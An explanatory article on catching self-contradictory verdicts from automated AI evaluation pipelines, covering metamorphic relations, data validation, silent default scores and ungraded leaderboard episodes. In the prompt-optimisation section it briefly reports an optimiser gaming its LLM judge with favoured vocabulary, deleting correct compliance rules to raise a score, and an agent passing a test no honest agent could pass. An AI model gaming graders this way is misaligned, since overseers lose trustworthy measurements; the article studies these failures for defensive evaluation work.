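# Catching Internally Inconsistent Verdicts from Automated Evaluation Pipelines

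## What it means for an automated verdict to contradict its own inputs

Developers test AI systems by giving them tasks and scoring their outputs, and they increasingly automate the scoring. An *evaluation pipeline* is the whole chain from a test task to a published score. Its central part is a *grader*, the program or model that turns a recorded output into a *verdict*, which may be pass or fail, a score, a preference between two answers, or an alarm. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) lists what now depends on verdicts from language models: benchmark scores, the choice of training data, reward signals in training, and decisions about which models to deploy. Usually there is no correct verdict available for comparison, but some errors can still be detected because the verdict contradicts something else in the pipeline, such as a database entry, a written rule or the grader's own explanation.

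### From task to published score

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an evaluation in which an agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. An *agent* is a model that acts over several steps by calling tools. The task specifies the agent's inputs and the criteria for success. Each attempt at the task is an *episode*, during which the surrounding software saves a *trajectory*, the ordered record of messages, tool calls and tool results. (Anthropic calls these a "trial" and a "transcript".) The *outcome* is separate from the trajectory and is the state of the environment when the agent stops. If a flight-booking agent ends by saying that it has booked the flight, that message is part of the trajectory, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

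Several graders then grade the refund episode. One queries the database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Another searches the trajectory for an identity check, a refund of at most 100 and a confirmation message. A turn counter enforces a ten-turn limit. A language model grades the conversation against a *rubric*, a set of written criteria that includes whether the agent showed empathy, and a *parser* extracts the score from the model's text. An aggregation step combines the results, either by requiring every grader to pass or by comparing a weighted total with a threshold, and then averages over tasks to get the reported number.

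A verdict can contradict its evidence at each of these steps. A task description may omit something the grader enforces. For example, Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, which showed that an agent could fail because the tests assumed a file path the task never gave. A grader that reads only the closing message will pass an agent that says it issued the refund but didn't. A parser that takes the first number in "4 of 5 criteria met, overall score 2" records a 4 instead of a 2. If the averaging step silently drops episodes on which the grader crashed, the published rate covers fewer episodes than its caption implies.

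There are three kinds of grader. *Code checks* match strings, run unit tests or query a database. Anthropic rates them as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer arrives in an unexpected form. An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted with criteria. It can grade free text that string matching can't, but its verdicts may vary from call to call. An *agent monitor* reads a trajectory and reports whether something went wrong along the way, even if the final result is fine. The safety judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), for example, assess a whole trajectory under a written policy and return "safe" or "unsafe". A monitor may itself be a language model or a few lines of code, so the categories overlap. The kind of grader matters mostly because it affects what a verdict can contradict. A string match gives no reasons for its verdict, while an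 LLM judge often does and a monitor can point to a particular step.

### Inconsistent, inaccurate, biased or merely noisy

A verdict is *internally inconsistent* when it cannot be true together with the pipeline's records, the verdict's explanation, the pipeline's other verdicts, or a rule the verdict supposedly applies. Let $v$ be the statement a verdict makes, such as "this episode met the criteria", and let $K$ be the set of statements in those other sources. The verdict is inconsistent with $K$ when $v$ and the statements in $K$ cannot all be true.

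A verdict contradicts the records if it is "pass" on a refund task but the database snapshot shows no refund. It contradicts its own explanation if the judge gives full marks but notes that the agent never verified the customer's identity, which the rubric requires. A verdict can also contradict a rule. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found tasks in its own benchmark where agents were instructed to reach a stated score, but the grading passed only runs that exceeded it. According to Anthropic, models that followed the instruction scored worse than models that ignored it.

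For two verdicts to contradict each other, we also need an assumption about how the cases relate. If a judge picks answer A when A comes first and answer B when B comes first, the two choices are incompatible only if we assume that presentation order doesn't affect the quality of the answers. That assumption is safe, but many others of this kind are not.

*Inaccuracy* is a different fault, in which the verdict is false regardless of what it agrees with. Anthropic describes an example from CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing published research, where the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the stored answer was "96.124991…". The verdict agreed with both the stored answer and the matching rule, so comparing it with either would not have revealed the error. An Anthropic researcher found it, along with ambiguous task descriptions and tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly. Claude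 Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after repairs and a move to a less restrictive scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools). Anthropic does not say how much of the rise came from the grading and how much from the scaffold.

*Bias* is a tendency to err in one direction across many cases. A judge that adds a point to every answer over 500 words is biased, but its scores can still form a coherent ranking. Other biases, such as position bias, do produce contradictions. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,120 pairs of answers and had three models compare each pair in both orders. The two verdicts disagreed in 25.3% of cases for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Some of these disagreements come from position bias and some from chance, since a judge can also give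 different verdicts on identical input.

*Random variation* is that last effect alone, where a judge gives different verdicts on identical input. Strictly speaking, those verdicts do contradict each other, but the remedy is different, namely to repeat the call and average the results. The German public-sector benchmark *MÖVE* (2026) ran its judge, GPT-4o Mini, ten times on 200 instances per task. The 95% confidence intervals for the mean scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, which is small compared with the full spread between models but about the same as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. Telling chance from a real response to an irrelevant change requires the repeat rate as a baseline. *JudgeSense* (2026) therefore compares a judge's agreement across rewordings of a request with the judge's agreement with itself. Even against this baseline, rewording lowered agreement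 on all four tasks across twenty-five judges.

### The oracle problem

Software testers met the underlying difficulty decades ago. An *oracle* is a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect, and the *oracle problem* is the difficulty of testing a program when nobody can say what its correct output is. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, compares a real oracle $D$ with an ideal one $G$, the ground truth, which is always right but which nobody can know outside trivial cases. $D$ is sound if it accepts nothing wrong, $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$, and complete if it rejects nothing right, $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete. Cem Kaner's essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls accepting wrong behaviour a miss and rejecting right behaviour a false alarm, and treats the oracle as only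 a tool that helps a person decide.

A grader is an oracle for the agent under test, but it is also a program that needs testing. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker would call it non-testable, her term for programs that people write because they do not know the answer. Anyone who had a full list of correct verdicts would not need the grader. Language models make the problem worse. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, that a question or a coding task may have many acceptable outputs, so there is no single correct one to store.

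### Three families of check

Without ground truth, a tester can still check conditions that correct outputs would have to meet. *Data validation* asks whether values are present, well formed, in range and distributed as expected. For checks on single records, with $D$ now the set of saved records and $\varphi$ the test, the requirement is

$$\forall r \in D:\ \varphi(r).$$

On a five-point scale, $\varphi$ might be "a score exists and lies between 1 and 5", and a record with a score of 45 fails it. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) argue for such checks in general because errors in the data can cancel the gains from a better algorithm.

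An *invariant* is a condition that must hold in every valid run. If $I$ is the condition and $\rho$ a run, then $I(\rho)$ is true for every valid $\rho$. The simplest example is a count:

$$n_{\text{pass}} + n_{\text{fail}} + n_{\text{ungraded}} = n_{\text{attempted}}.$$

A run with 60 passes, 30 failures and 5 ungraded episodes out of 100 attempts is missing five episodes, even though every remaining record may be well formed. Similar checks can run on a model's live output. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) describes functions over a model's inputs and outputs that flag likely errors, such as when an object in a video rapidly changes class. These functions caught errors the model made with high confidence, which a monitor based on the model's uncertainty would have missed.

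A *metamorphic relation* is a rule on how outputs for related inputs must relate. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication from a relation between inputs to a relation between outputs:

$$\mathcal{R}_i(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow \mathcal{R}_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)), \qquad n \ge 2.$$

The usual toy example is the sine function. Few people can tell by looking whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12). But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a program that returns clearly different values for sin(12) and sin(π − 12) has a bug, whichever value is right.

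Two kinds of relation are useful to distinguish for graders. An *invariance relation* requires the verdict to stay the same after an edit. For example, adding a blank line to the end of an essay should not change its mark. A *directional relation* requires the verdict to change, or to move in a particular direction. For example, deleting the only correct step from a proof should not raise its score.

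*A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes between the last two families. An invariant must hold within each execution, whereas a metamorphic relation connects different executions. A tester can therefore run data validation and invariants over existing files, but a metamorphic test usually requires calling the grader again.

### Where metamorphic testing came from

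Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They objected that testers usually set aside tests that a program had passed, although the outputs could suggest better tests. In one of their examples, a binary search over the array 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 has a bug that makes it skip an element whenever it moves right. A search for 25 correctly returns position 6, but searches for its neighbours, 18 and 40, fail and expose the bug.

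In that example the tester knows what to expect. A grader's position is closer to the report's shortest-path example, where nobody can easily confirm that a route from x to y in a large graph is the shortest. But a tester can run the program from y to x, or from x to a point on the returned route and then from that point to y. If the graph is undirected, the reversed distance and the sum of the two parts must both equal the original distance.

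Identity checks on numerical programs predate the 1998 report, as Segura and colleagues note. The report extended the idea to relations of any type, including inequalities. The survey by Segura and colleagues found 119 papers up to 2015, in more than twelve application areas. One relation for web search is that adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the method into serious use in language testing with a tool named CheckList. The tool combines simple cases with known labels ("minimum functionality tests") with invariance and directional tests, which run on unlabelled text. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on commercial systems that rate the sentiment of a text. Swapping one place name for another in tweets to airlines changed the prediction of Google's system in 20.8% of tests. Appending a negative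 phrase such as "You are lame." made its rating more positive by over 0.1 in 34.6% of tests. By mid-2024, Cho and colleagues could collect 191 distinct relations for language tasks from 44 papers, the earliest from 2018.

### What a violation shows, and what a pass shows

A relation between outputs is valid if correct outputs always satisfy it. If two outputs violate a valid relation, at least one of them is wrong, but the violation doesn't show which. Cho and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It answered "neutral" for the original and "entailment" for a paraphrase. The first answer was right, but a person had to read the sentences to establish that. Segura, Towey and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic testing*, consider it a main strength of the method that a tester can know a program is faulty without knowing whether a given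 output is correct.

A verdict can also contradict a record without it being clear which is wrong. If the verdict is "pass" but the database shows no refund, the grader may have erred, or the database snapshot may have been taken before the refund went through.

Violations also set a lower bound on the error rate. Suppose a grader marks 100 answers, then marks them again after a harmless change of format, and 20 verdicts flip. Each flipped pair contains at least one wrong verdict, so at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are wrong. In general, a flip rate of $p$ under a valid invariance relation implies an error rate of at least $p/2$. The order swaps of Feng and colleagues therefore imply that at least an eighth of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's judgments on those pairs were wrong, and at least 38% of Llama3-8B-Instruct's. These bounds hold only if the relation is valid, and a badly chosen one produces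 false alarms.

Passing a consistency check does not show that a verdict is correct. Chen and colleagues noted in 1998 that when one program checks another, a rejection shows that the output is wrong, but an acceptance does not show that it is right. A grader that returns "pass" for every input produces well-formed verdicts and counts that add up, and it satisfies every invariance relation. It also satisfies weak directional relations, such as one requiring that a score not rise after an edit. Only a relation that requires the output to change can expose it. A flip rate of zero is therefore compatible with any error rate from 0 to 100%.

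*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge's steadiness and sensitivity do not constrain each other. Steadiness, $S$, is the probability that a verdict stays the same under an edit that should not matter, and sensitivity, $R$, is the probability that it changes under an edit that should. A judge that always gives the same verdict has $S = 1$ and $R = 0$, but a judge can be constructed with any pair of values between 0 and 1. In the paper's tests, real judges were far steadier than they were sensitive.

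## Missing, malformed and default values in grading data

Even a single verdict can be inconsistent, as when a judge returns text with no score but the results table shows one. The number usually comes from an error-handling branch in the parser. Because it is a valid value, later steps treat it like any other score.

### A default score that beat the judge

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of automatic prompt optimisation. One language model rewrites a prompt, a grader scores the outputs that the new prompt produces, and the software keeps the new prompt if the score improves. Wahi ran such loops on ten test suites of 9 to 100 cases each. Nine covered contracts and compliance documents. The tenth asked an LLM judge to rate 54 software repositories from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability, and there the optimiser was rewriting the judge's own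 prompt. It aimed for a low mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's ratings $\hat{y}_i$ and the reference ratings $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|.$$

In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder string. The judge then returned prose without the expected rating fields. The parser raised errors, and the harness (the software that runs the evaluation) caught them and entered a 3 for every quality. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the selection step promoted the broken prompt.

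Four invented repositories show how this can happen.

| | A | B | C | D | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | |
| Judge's score | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Default score | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |

The judge's scores are too high but still informative. They correlate with the human scores at 0.5, and the highest goes to the best repository. The default is the same for every repository, so it carries no information about quality, yet using it in place of the judge's scores halves the error. Counting exact matches would also favor the default, which matches two human scores while the judge matches one. Computing the correlation would have exposed the problem, because correlation is undefined for a constant.

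The error of a constant $c$ is the average distance of the human reference scores from $c$, whatever the judge did. It is smallest when $c$ is the median, and on a five-point scale 3 is often close to the median. A fallback of 3 therefore beats any judge whose average error is larger than the reference scores' average distance from 3. In Wahi's later experiments, the starting prompt had an error of 0.67. If the reference scores were spread as before, the same bug would have made a broken prompt look bad, and the optimiser would have rejected it.

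### A default label and a deleted rule

Defaults can corrupt the reference answers too. In Wahi, a loading script converted feedback from human contract reviewers into compliance labels, "violative" or "non-violative". The script wrote "non-violative" whenever a record's metadata lacked a particular string, even where the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement that lacked mandatory tax clauses therefore entered the suite as "non-violative". The agent under test correctly flagged the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the finding as a false positive.

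In a one-off evaluation, the agent would have lost one mark from this. Here, the optimiser treated the correct finding as the fault to repair and deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse.

Wahi argues from such cases that optimisation amplifies a grader's errors rather than averaging them out. The measured score of a candidate prompt is $s = q + e$, where $q$ is its true quality and $e$ is the grader's error. Picking the candidate with the highest $s$ favours a large $e$ as well as a large $q$. If $e$ is random, a second evaluation will often reveal the mistake, but a default produces the same $e$ every time, so re-running the test does not reveal it. The optimiser can also find errors by itself. In one of Wahi's suites, it learned to pack every explanation with vocabulary that the judge favoured, and the pass rate for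 reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% with no change in how precisely the agent identified defects.

### Zeros that nobody measured

Another of Wahi's parsing failures affected an agent whose classifications were correct. Under a revised prompt, the agent returned a list of findings as instructed, but the harness expected a single object in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The scoring script crashed when it called a method that lists don't have. Depending on how the harness handled the crash, the run either halted or recorded a pass rate of 0%, in which case the loop discarded a sound revision.

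*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common such breakdowns can be. On a benchmark of 489 software-repair tasks, it compared conventional scoring scripts with SWE-Judge, an agent that reads the code and runs tests itself. Of 3,267 disagreements sorted by cause, 1,072 (32.8%) were attributed to a breakdown of the scripted pipeline. Several involved the search library Apache Lucene. The agent being graded had set up a working build environment, and the test report showed 108 passes and no failures. But the script's parser was written for the output of one build tool, Maven, and Lucene uses another, Gradle, so the parser couldn't read the report and gave a score of zero. In about 178 other cases, a state file for Node.js packages was missing or corrupt, so every later command failed and the tests never reached the agent's code.

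Human reviewers sided with SWE-Judge in 366 of 371 disagreements. That figure probably overstates SWE-Judge's accuracy, because the reviewers could see its score and reasoning when they decided. The Lucene cases are stronger evidence, since the test report doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. When Guan and colleagues compared SWE-Judge with human scores on six dimensions of 489 complete runs, 31 of its 2,934 scores were also missing because it had returned nothing parseable. They rightly left these out and reported the reduced counts.

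Two of SWE-Judge's other rules are more debatable. Where the Node.js file was corrupt, it gave credit based on reading the patch, which replaces a false zero with a score that no test run supports. If the environment fails in a complete run, it enters zero for the later execution scores. Guan and colleagues disclose this rule, but it means that a zero for those scores can mean either "ran and failed" or "never ran".

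Recording two outcomes as one can mislead even when every pass rate is right. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi et al., 2026) tested language models on pairs of programming problems. In each pair, one problem has a known fast (polynomial-time) algorithm and the other is NP-complete, so no such algorithm is known for it. The grader for the polynomial-time problems recorded wrong answers, crashes and timeouts separately, but the grader for the NP-complete problems had no category for crashes and counted them as wrong answers.

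Sayeedi and colleagues noticed this and re-ran a random sample of 300 supposed wrong answers. They found 170 crashes, 128 genuine wrong answers and 2 runs that were borderline slow. The crash share of the sample is thus 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.6 points either way. The grader had tagged 77.8% of all NP-complete failures as wrong answers, so the corrected shares are

$$0.567 \times 77.8\% \approx 44.1\% \text{ crashes}, \qquad 0.427 \times 77.8\% \approx 33.2\% \text{ wrong answers}.$$

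The correction changes no pass rates, because a crash counts as a failure under either label, but it does change the explanation of the failures. On the fast problems, 46.6% of failures were wrong answers. The raw figure for the NP-complete problems is 77.8%, which would suggest that they mainly lead models to wrong answers, but the corrected figure of 33.2% suggests the opposite. Nearly half of the sampled crashes were syntax or indentation errors, caused by programs being cut off at the token limit or by prose inside the code block. Another 4% came from importing packages that the test machine didn't have, and these probably have nothing to do with a model's grasp of hard problems.

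*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) shows how to report cases that cannot be graded. Its method alternately improves the prompts of a task-solving agent and of the agent's LLM grader. On a spreadsheet-editing benchmark, the reference evaluator could not handle five of the 320 test tasks, so the paper reports accuracy on the other 315. Because it gives both numbers, readers can work out how much the ungraded tasks might matter. The DUET agent scored 84.7%, and the best competing method that started from the same grader scored 82.8%. If the DUET agent had failed all five ungraded tasks and its competitor had passed them all, the scores would be 83.4% and 83.1%. The DUET agent would still lead, but by less than the variation between training runs.

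A silent default would do more harm inside DUET's training loop, which prioritises tasks whose grade has recently changed. The loop measures the change for task $i$ as $r_i(k) = |s_i(k) - s_i(k-1)|$, where $s_i(k)$ is the grade on the $k$-th attempt. Suppose a task is graded 0.8, then has a parsing failure that the software stores as 0, then is graded 0.8 again. The rule would register two changes of 0.8, and the optimiser would keep returning to the task even though only the parsing outcome had changed.

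### Wahi's mechanical gates

Wahi's remedy is to give simple mechanical checks the last word. In the resulting system, PROCTOR, one model diagnoses failures, another drafts a patch to the prompt, and a third, the Teacher, reviews the draft. Only a coordinating agent can run tests or apply a patch. Let $M(p) = 1$ if patch $p$ passes the mechanical checks and $T(p) = 1$ if the Teacher approves it. The coordinator applies the patch to the current prompt $S$ only if

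$$M(p) \wedge T(p) = 1,$$

and keeps it only if the measured pass rate $R$ does not fall:

$$R(S \oplus p) \ge R(S).$$

The mechanical checks limit a patch to one new example and, normally, two edits. They reject added text that tells the agent to read files or run commands. They also apply the patch provisionally to confirm that the prompt still parses and still declares the same output format, which is how Wahi addresses the crash on lists. The pass-rate rule does not protect against a default that raises the score, because the prompt without a rubric won under the same kind of rule.

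Over roughly fifty iterations the gates logged 13 rejections or reversions. Wahi describes each as a corrupted or regressed promotion that did not happen, but the details support a weaker claim. Six were patches that had passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher, and the coordinator withdrew them only after the pass rate dropped, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two more were patches with too many examples, but the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples while the gate allowed one. Another was the prompt without a rubric, but Wahi contradicts this elsewhere by saying that the loop promoted that prompt and only a human audit caught it. The remaining four were three attempts to add forbidden tool instructions and one run in which an agent passed a test case that no honest agent could pass.

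Wahi's paper is a single-author field report on internal systems that outsiders can't inspect. Most figures come from single runs on one family of models, and there is no control run without the mechanical checks. The reference scores for code quality are partly synthetic, since engineers rated 15 of the 54 repositories and a model tuned to their ratings labelled the other 39. The incidents are good evidence that these failures happen, and the mechanisms are easy to reproduce on paper, but they don't show how often the failures occur or how many the gates prevent.

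### Tools for validating data

Engineers who maintain ordinary machine-learning data have dealt with the same faults for years. *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, the 2019 paper mentioned earlier, gives the example of a bug that makes a remote call fail and sets a feature to −1 for part of the data. The model keeps making predictions, but they are less accurate for that part, and the bad values later enter its training data. The −1 is like Wahi's 3 but easier to spot.

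The standard checks are simple. A schema check confirms that a table has the expected columns, and a type check confirms that a score is stored as a number such as 4, not as text such as "4 out of 5". Range checks reject scores outside the scale. Null checks find missing required values, and uniqueness checks find duplicate cases. Drift tests compare a column's distribution with an earlier one.

Several open-source libraries provide these checks. Pandera lets a Python programmer declare the type, range and uniqueness of each column, and it rejects empty cells unless the programmer permits them. Great Expectations expresses checks as named "expectations", such as one that every value in a column lies between two limits, and reports the results. Deequ, from Amazon, runs similar tests on tables too large for one machine and can compare a dataset's statistics with those of earlier versions. TensorFlow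 Data Validation, from Google, drafts a schema from existing data and flags later data that departs from it. Somebody has to review that draft, because a schema inferred from a faulty run will accept the same fault in later data.

Some settings in Pandera and Great Expectations can reintroduce the problem. Range checks in both skip empty cells by default, so a column with half its scores missing can pass. Great Expectations also lets users allow a set share of violations, which is reasonable for customer addresses but risky when 2% of cases decides a ranking. Pandera can fill missing values with a default before it runs any checks, as Wahi's harness did.

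For categories, TensorFlow Data Validation measures drift by the largest change in any one value's share:

$$d_\infty(p, q) = \max_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

In the four-repository example, the judge gave a 3 to a quarter of the cases and the fallback gave a 3 to all of them, so $d_\infty = 0.75$, which any sensible threshold would catch. However, if the parser fails on only 5% of cases, the distance can't exceed 0.05. In a suite of only 17 cases, the observed share of a value whose true share is one half has a standard error of about 0.12, so a threshold of 0.1 would often raise false alarms. Drift can also be intended, as when an optimiser corrects a judge that scores too high, so an alarm is a reason to read a few raw replies rather than proof of an error.

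### Eight checks for a table of verdicts

The following checks would have caught the incidents above. They use a results table in which each row holds one verdict, with the judge's raw reply, a score, a status, the exit code of any program that ran, the number of tests found, and the reference label and where it came from.

| Check | Incident it would have caught |
|---|---|
| The raw reply is a single object with every required rating, each a whole number from 1 to 5 | Wahi's judge without a rubric, and the list that crashed the scoring script |
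| The score is empty unless the status is "graded", and every other status names an error | The default score of 3 |
| A second, strict parser run on the saved reply returns the score in the table | The default score of 3, even if the harness had marked it "graded" |
| Every label comes from an explicit reviewer decision | The inverted compliance labels |
| Every graded test run found at least one test | The zero for Lucene in Guan and colleagues |
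| A row says "wrong answer" only if the program exited normally | The hidden crashes in Sayeedi and colleagues |
| No error message appears in more than ten rows | The corrupt Node.js file |
| Scores take at least two values, and their distribution is close to that of the last accepted run | The default score of 3 |

A check that each combination of run, case and grader version appears only once belongs with them, because a harness that retries after a crash can easily save two verdicts for one case. None of the incidents above involved duplicates.

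Most of these checks depend on information that a carelessly written harness discards. If Wahi's parser had saved only the 3s, a validator could have detected that the column was constant, but if only some of the 3s were defaults, it could not have distinguished them from the real ones. So the harness has to keep the raw reply and record the failure as a failure. An empty score with an error status lets a long run continue after a bad reply just as well as a 3 does. Whoever computes the average can then decide separately and openly how to treat the empty scores.

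The checks take almost no compute compared with the evaluation itself. For one 100-case run, Wahi recorded about 45 million tokens for running the test suite and about 15 thousand for diagnosing failures, drafting the patch and reviewing it. It makes sense to validate the first few replies and abort if none of them parses. The validation rules should come from the same file as the judge's instructions, because otherwise the two drift apart, as Wahi's limits on examples did.

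### Wrong values in the right format

None of this helps catch a verdict that is well formed but false. Wahi's judge gave a backend service 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional names, although the service never released the memory it allocated and would eventually crash. The human expert gave it a 1, but both scores pass every check of type and range.

Code checks produce such values too. Wahi's compliance suites compare the passage an agent quotes with a reference passage, and pass it if at least half of the distinct words across the two passages appear in both. If the reference has 40 distinct words and the agent quotes only the operative clause, which contains 18 of them, the overlap is 18/40 = 0.45 and the agent fails. Wahi reports that human readers accept such abridged quotations as correct.

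Exit codes have a similar weakness. In one SWE-Cycle task, an agent had to write a test that fails on buggy code and passes once the bug is fixed. Its test imported a function that exists only in the fixed version, so on the buggy version the import failed before any test ran. The exit codes were accurate, but the script checked nothing else and awarded full marks for a failure unrelated to the bug.

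Guan and colleagues' classification gives a rough idea of the proportions. Besides the 1,072 breakdowns, they attribute 1,176 disagreements to scripts that were too strict and 882 to scripts that were too lenient. These two groups make up 63% of the total, and in most of these cases the pipeline presumably ran as designed and stored a valid number. Better validation of the results table would have missed nearly all of these errors.

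Comparing a value with related data can catch some well-formed errors. The inverted labels were valid entries in a column that allowed only two values, but the reviewer's comment in the same record contradicted them. Published figures can be checked in the same way. Guan and colleagues also had reviewers examine 86 cases in which the script and SWE-Judge agreed, and report that the reviewers confirmed 85 of the 86 verdicts, or 97.8%. That percentage would pass a range check, but 85 divided by 86 is 98.8%.

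## Scores that do not match the evaluation's own records

A reader can recompute a percentage from just the two counts beside it. A pipeline usually also saves logs of model calls, lists of the agent's actions and the final state of a database, and the published figures should agree with all of these records.

*Accounting invariants* are conditions that tie those figures to the saved records. One is the episode count from earlier, now with a separate entry for crashes: graded, ungraded and errored episodes must add up to the number attempted. The *graded fraction* is $g = n_{\text{graded}} / n_{\text{attempted}}$. A run's cost must equal the total price of its distinct model calls,

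$$C = \sum_{u \in U} c(u),$$

where $U$ contains each call once, however many log entries describe it. Replaying the agent's recorded actions $A$ from the starting state $s_0$ must reproduce the recorded reward $r$, so that $R(s_0, A) = r$ for the benchmark's reward function $R$. Finally, every recorded action must have a known author, which may be the agent, the simulated user or the grader.

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) applied such tests to two public leaderboards, using only their published files, and found violations of all of these conditions. One is HAL, run by a group at Princeton. Its paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), describes 21,730 episodes across nine benchmarks and a shared harness meant to eliminate common implementation bugs. The other is for τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks from the company Sierra. Both leaderboards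 are well maintained, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the violations.

### Episodes that the grader never scored

TAU-bench Airline, one of HAL's benchmarks, has 50 tasks in which an agent handles flight reservations for a customer played by a language model. HAL ran nine models under two scaffolds, one written for this benchmark (Tool-Calling) and one meant for any benchmark (the Generalist). On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower overall and did worse with eight of the nine models. These results seemed to show that a general-purpose agent does much worse on a specialised task.

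TAU-bench computes a reward only when an episode formally ends. That happens when the agent calls a terminating tool, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or when the simulated customer answers a message with a stop marker. The Generalist runs its own loop to completion, sends one closing message and exits. If it transferred the customer along the way, the grader runs. Otherwise the episode usually stays open, because the simulated customer didn't ask for the closing message and doesn't answer it with the stop marker. The grader then never compares the database with the expected state, and HAL stores a reward of zero. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of the Generalist's.

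Liu replayed the agent's own actions from the ungraded episodes and applied the benchmark's reward function to the result. The Generalist's pooled accuracy on the 41 tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.43. Tool-Calling barely moved, and the 13-point gap became a tie. Five of the models give an idea of how uneven the correction was:

| Model | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded |
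|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Only Gemini 2.0 Flash changed sides. Each Generalist figure is based on 40 to 82 records, so the remaining gaps of a few points mean little.

Most of the gain comes from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. On these tasks the benchmark passes any episode that leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that did nothing would pass. This is a weakness of the benchmark's rule, but Tool-Calling had already benefited from it. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's score still rose from 0.28 to 0.33. In all 23 ungraded episodes that passed on these tasks, the agent's own tool calls include the required change, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

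A checker should test exactly what the task statement specifies, a standard given in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). The airline tasks concern reservations, so the zeros were unfair even if closing a conversation properly is part of customer service. Benchmark designers who want to measure closings can score them separately.

Offline grading can also be wrong, so Liu tested it on episodes that HAL had already graded. It reproduced the recorded reward for 97% of Tool-Calling's records and 84% of the Generalist's. In nearly all of the Generalist's mismatches, HAL had recorded a pass and the offline replay gave a fail, so 0.43 is more likely too low than too high.

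### A bound that any reader can compute

If a leaderboard publishes the graded fraction, readers can work out how much the ungraded episodes might matter. Suppose an agent attempts $N$ episodes and the grader scores $gN$ of them, of which $P$ pass. If the leaderboard counts the rest as failures, the published accuracy is $a = P/N$. Of the $(1-g)N$ ungraded episodes, some unknown number $x$ would have passed, anywhere from none to all. The accuracy with every episode graded is $(P + x)/N$, so

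$$a \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; a + (1 - g).$$

For the Generalist, $a = 0.30$ and $g = 0.51$ give a range from 0.30 to 0.79. The upper end is approximate, because $a$ covers 41 tasks and $g$ covers all the airline episodes. Liu's corrected 0.43 lies inside the range. Tool-Calling's range is only two points wide, but its 13-point lead doesn't show which agent is better, because the Generalist's score is uncertain by 49 points.

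Leaving the ungraded episodes out of the average would not have fixed this. The average would have been roughly 0.30/0.51 ≈ 0.59, well above 0.43, because the graded episodes were not a random sample. Whether the grader ran depended on how the agent ended the conversation.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026) builds the same bound into its reporting rules. If an episode remains unscorable after a rerun, the benchmark publishes one summary with the unknown result set to 0 and another with it set to 1. It applies the worst-case assumption from the earlier DUET comparison to the difference between two conditions, once in each direction. Known failures, such as an agent exhausting its budget, never count as unknown, because otherwise an agent could widen the gap between its two summaries by giving up. Every episode in the data collected so far was scorable, so both summaries equal the ordinary score.

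The bound assumes the grader was right wherever it ran. *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* drops that assumption and checks whether the stored files for each case support the benchmark's claim, contradict it or leave it undecided. AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, had a reported score of 61.0%, but the files left half the cases undecided and supported only a range from 15.9% to 65.9%. The files supported AppWorld's reported score of 73.3% exactly. The retail benchmark tau3-retail had a reported score of 77.0%, but the files supported a range of 70.7% to 71.0%, so the score was too high even if every undecided case counts as a success.

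### How fifty repositories count failures

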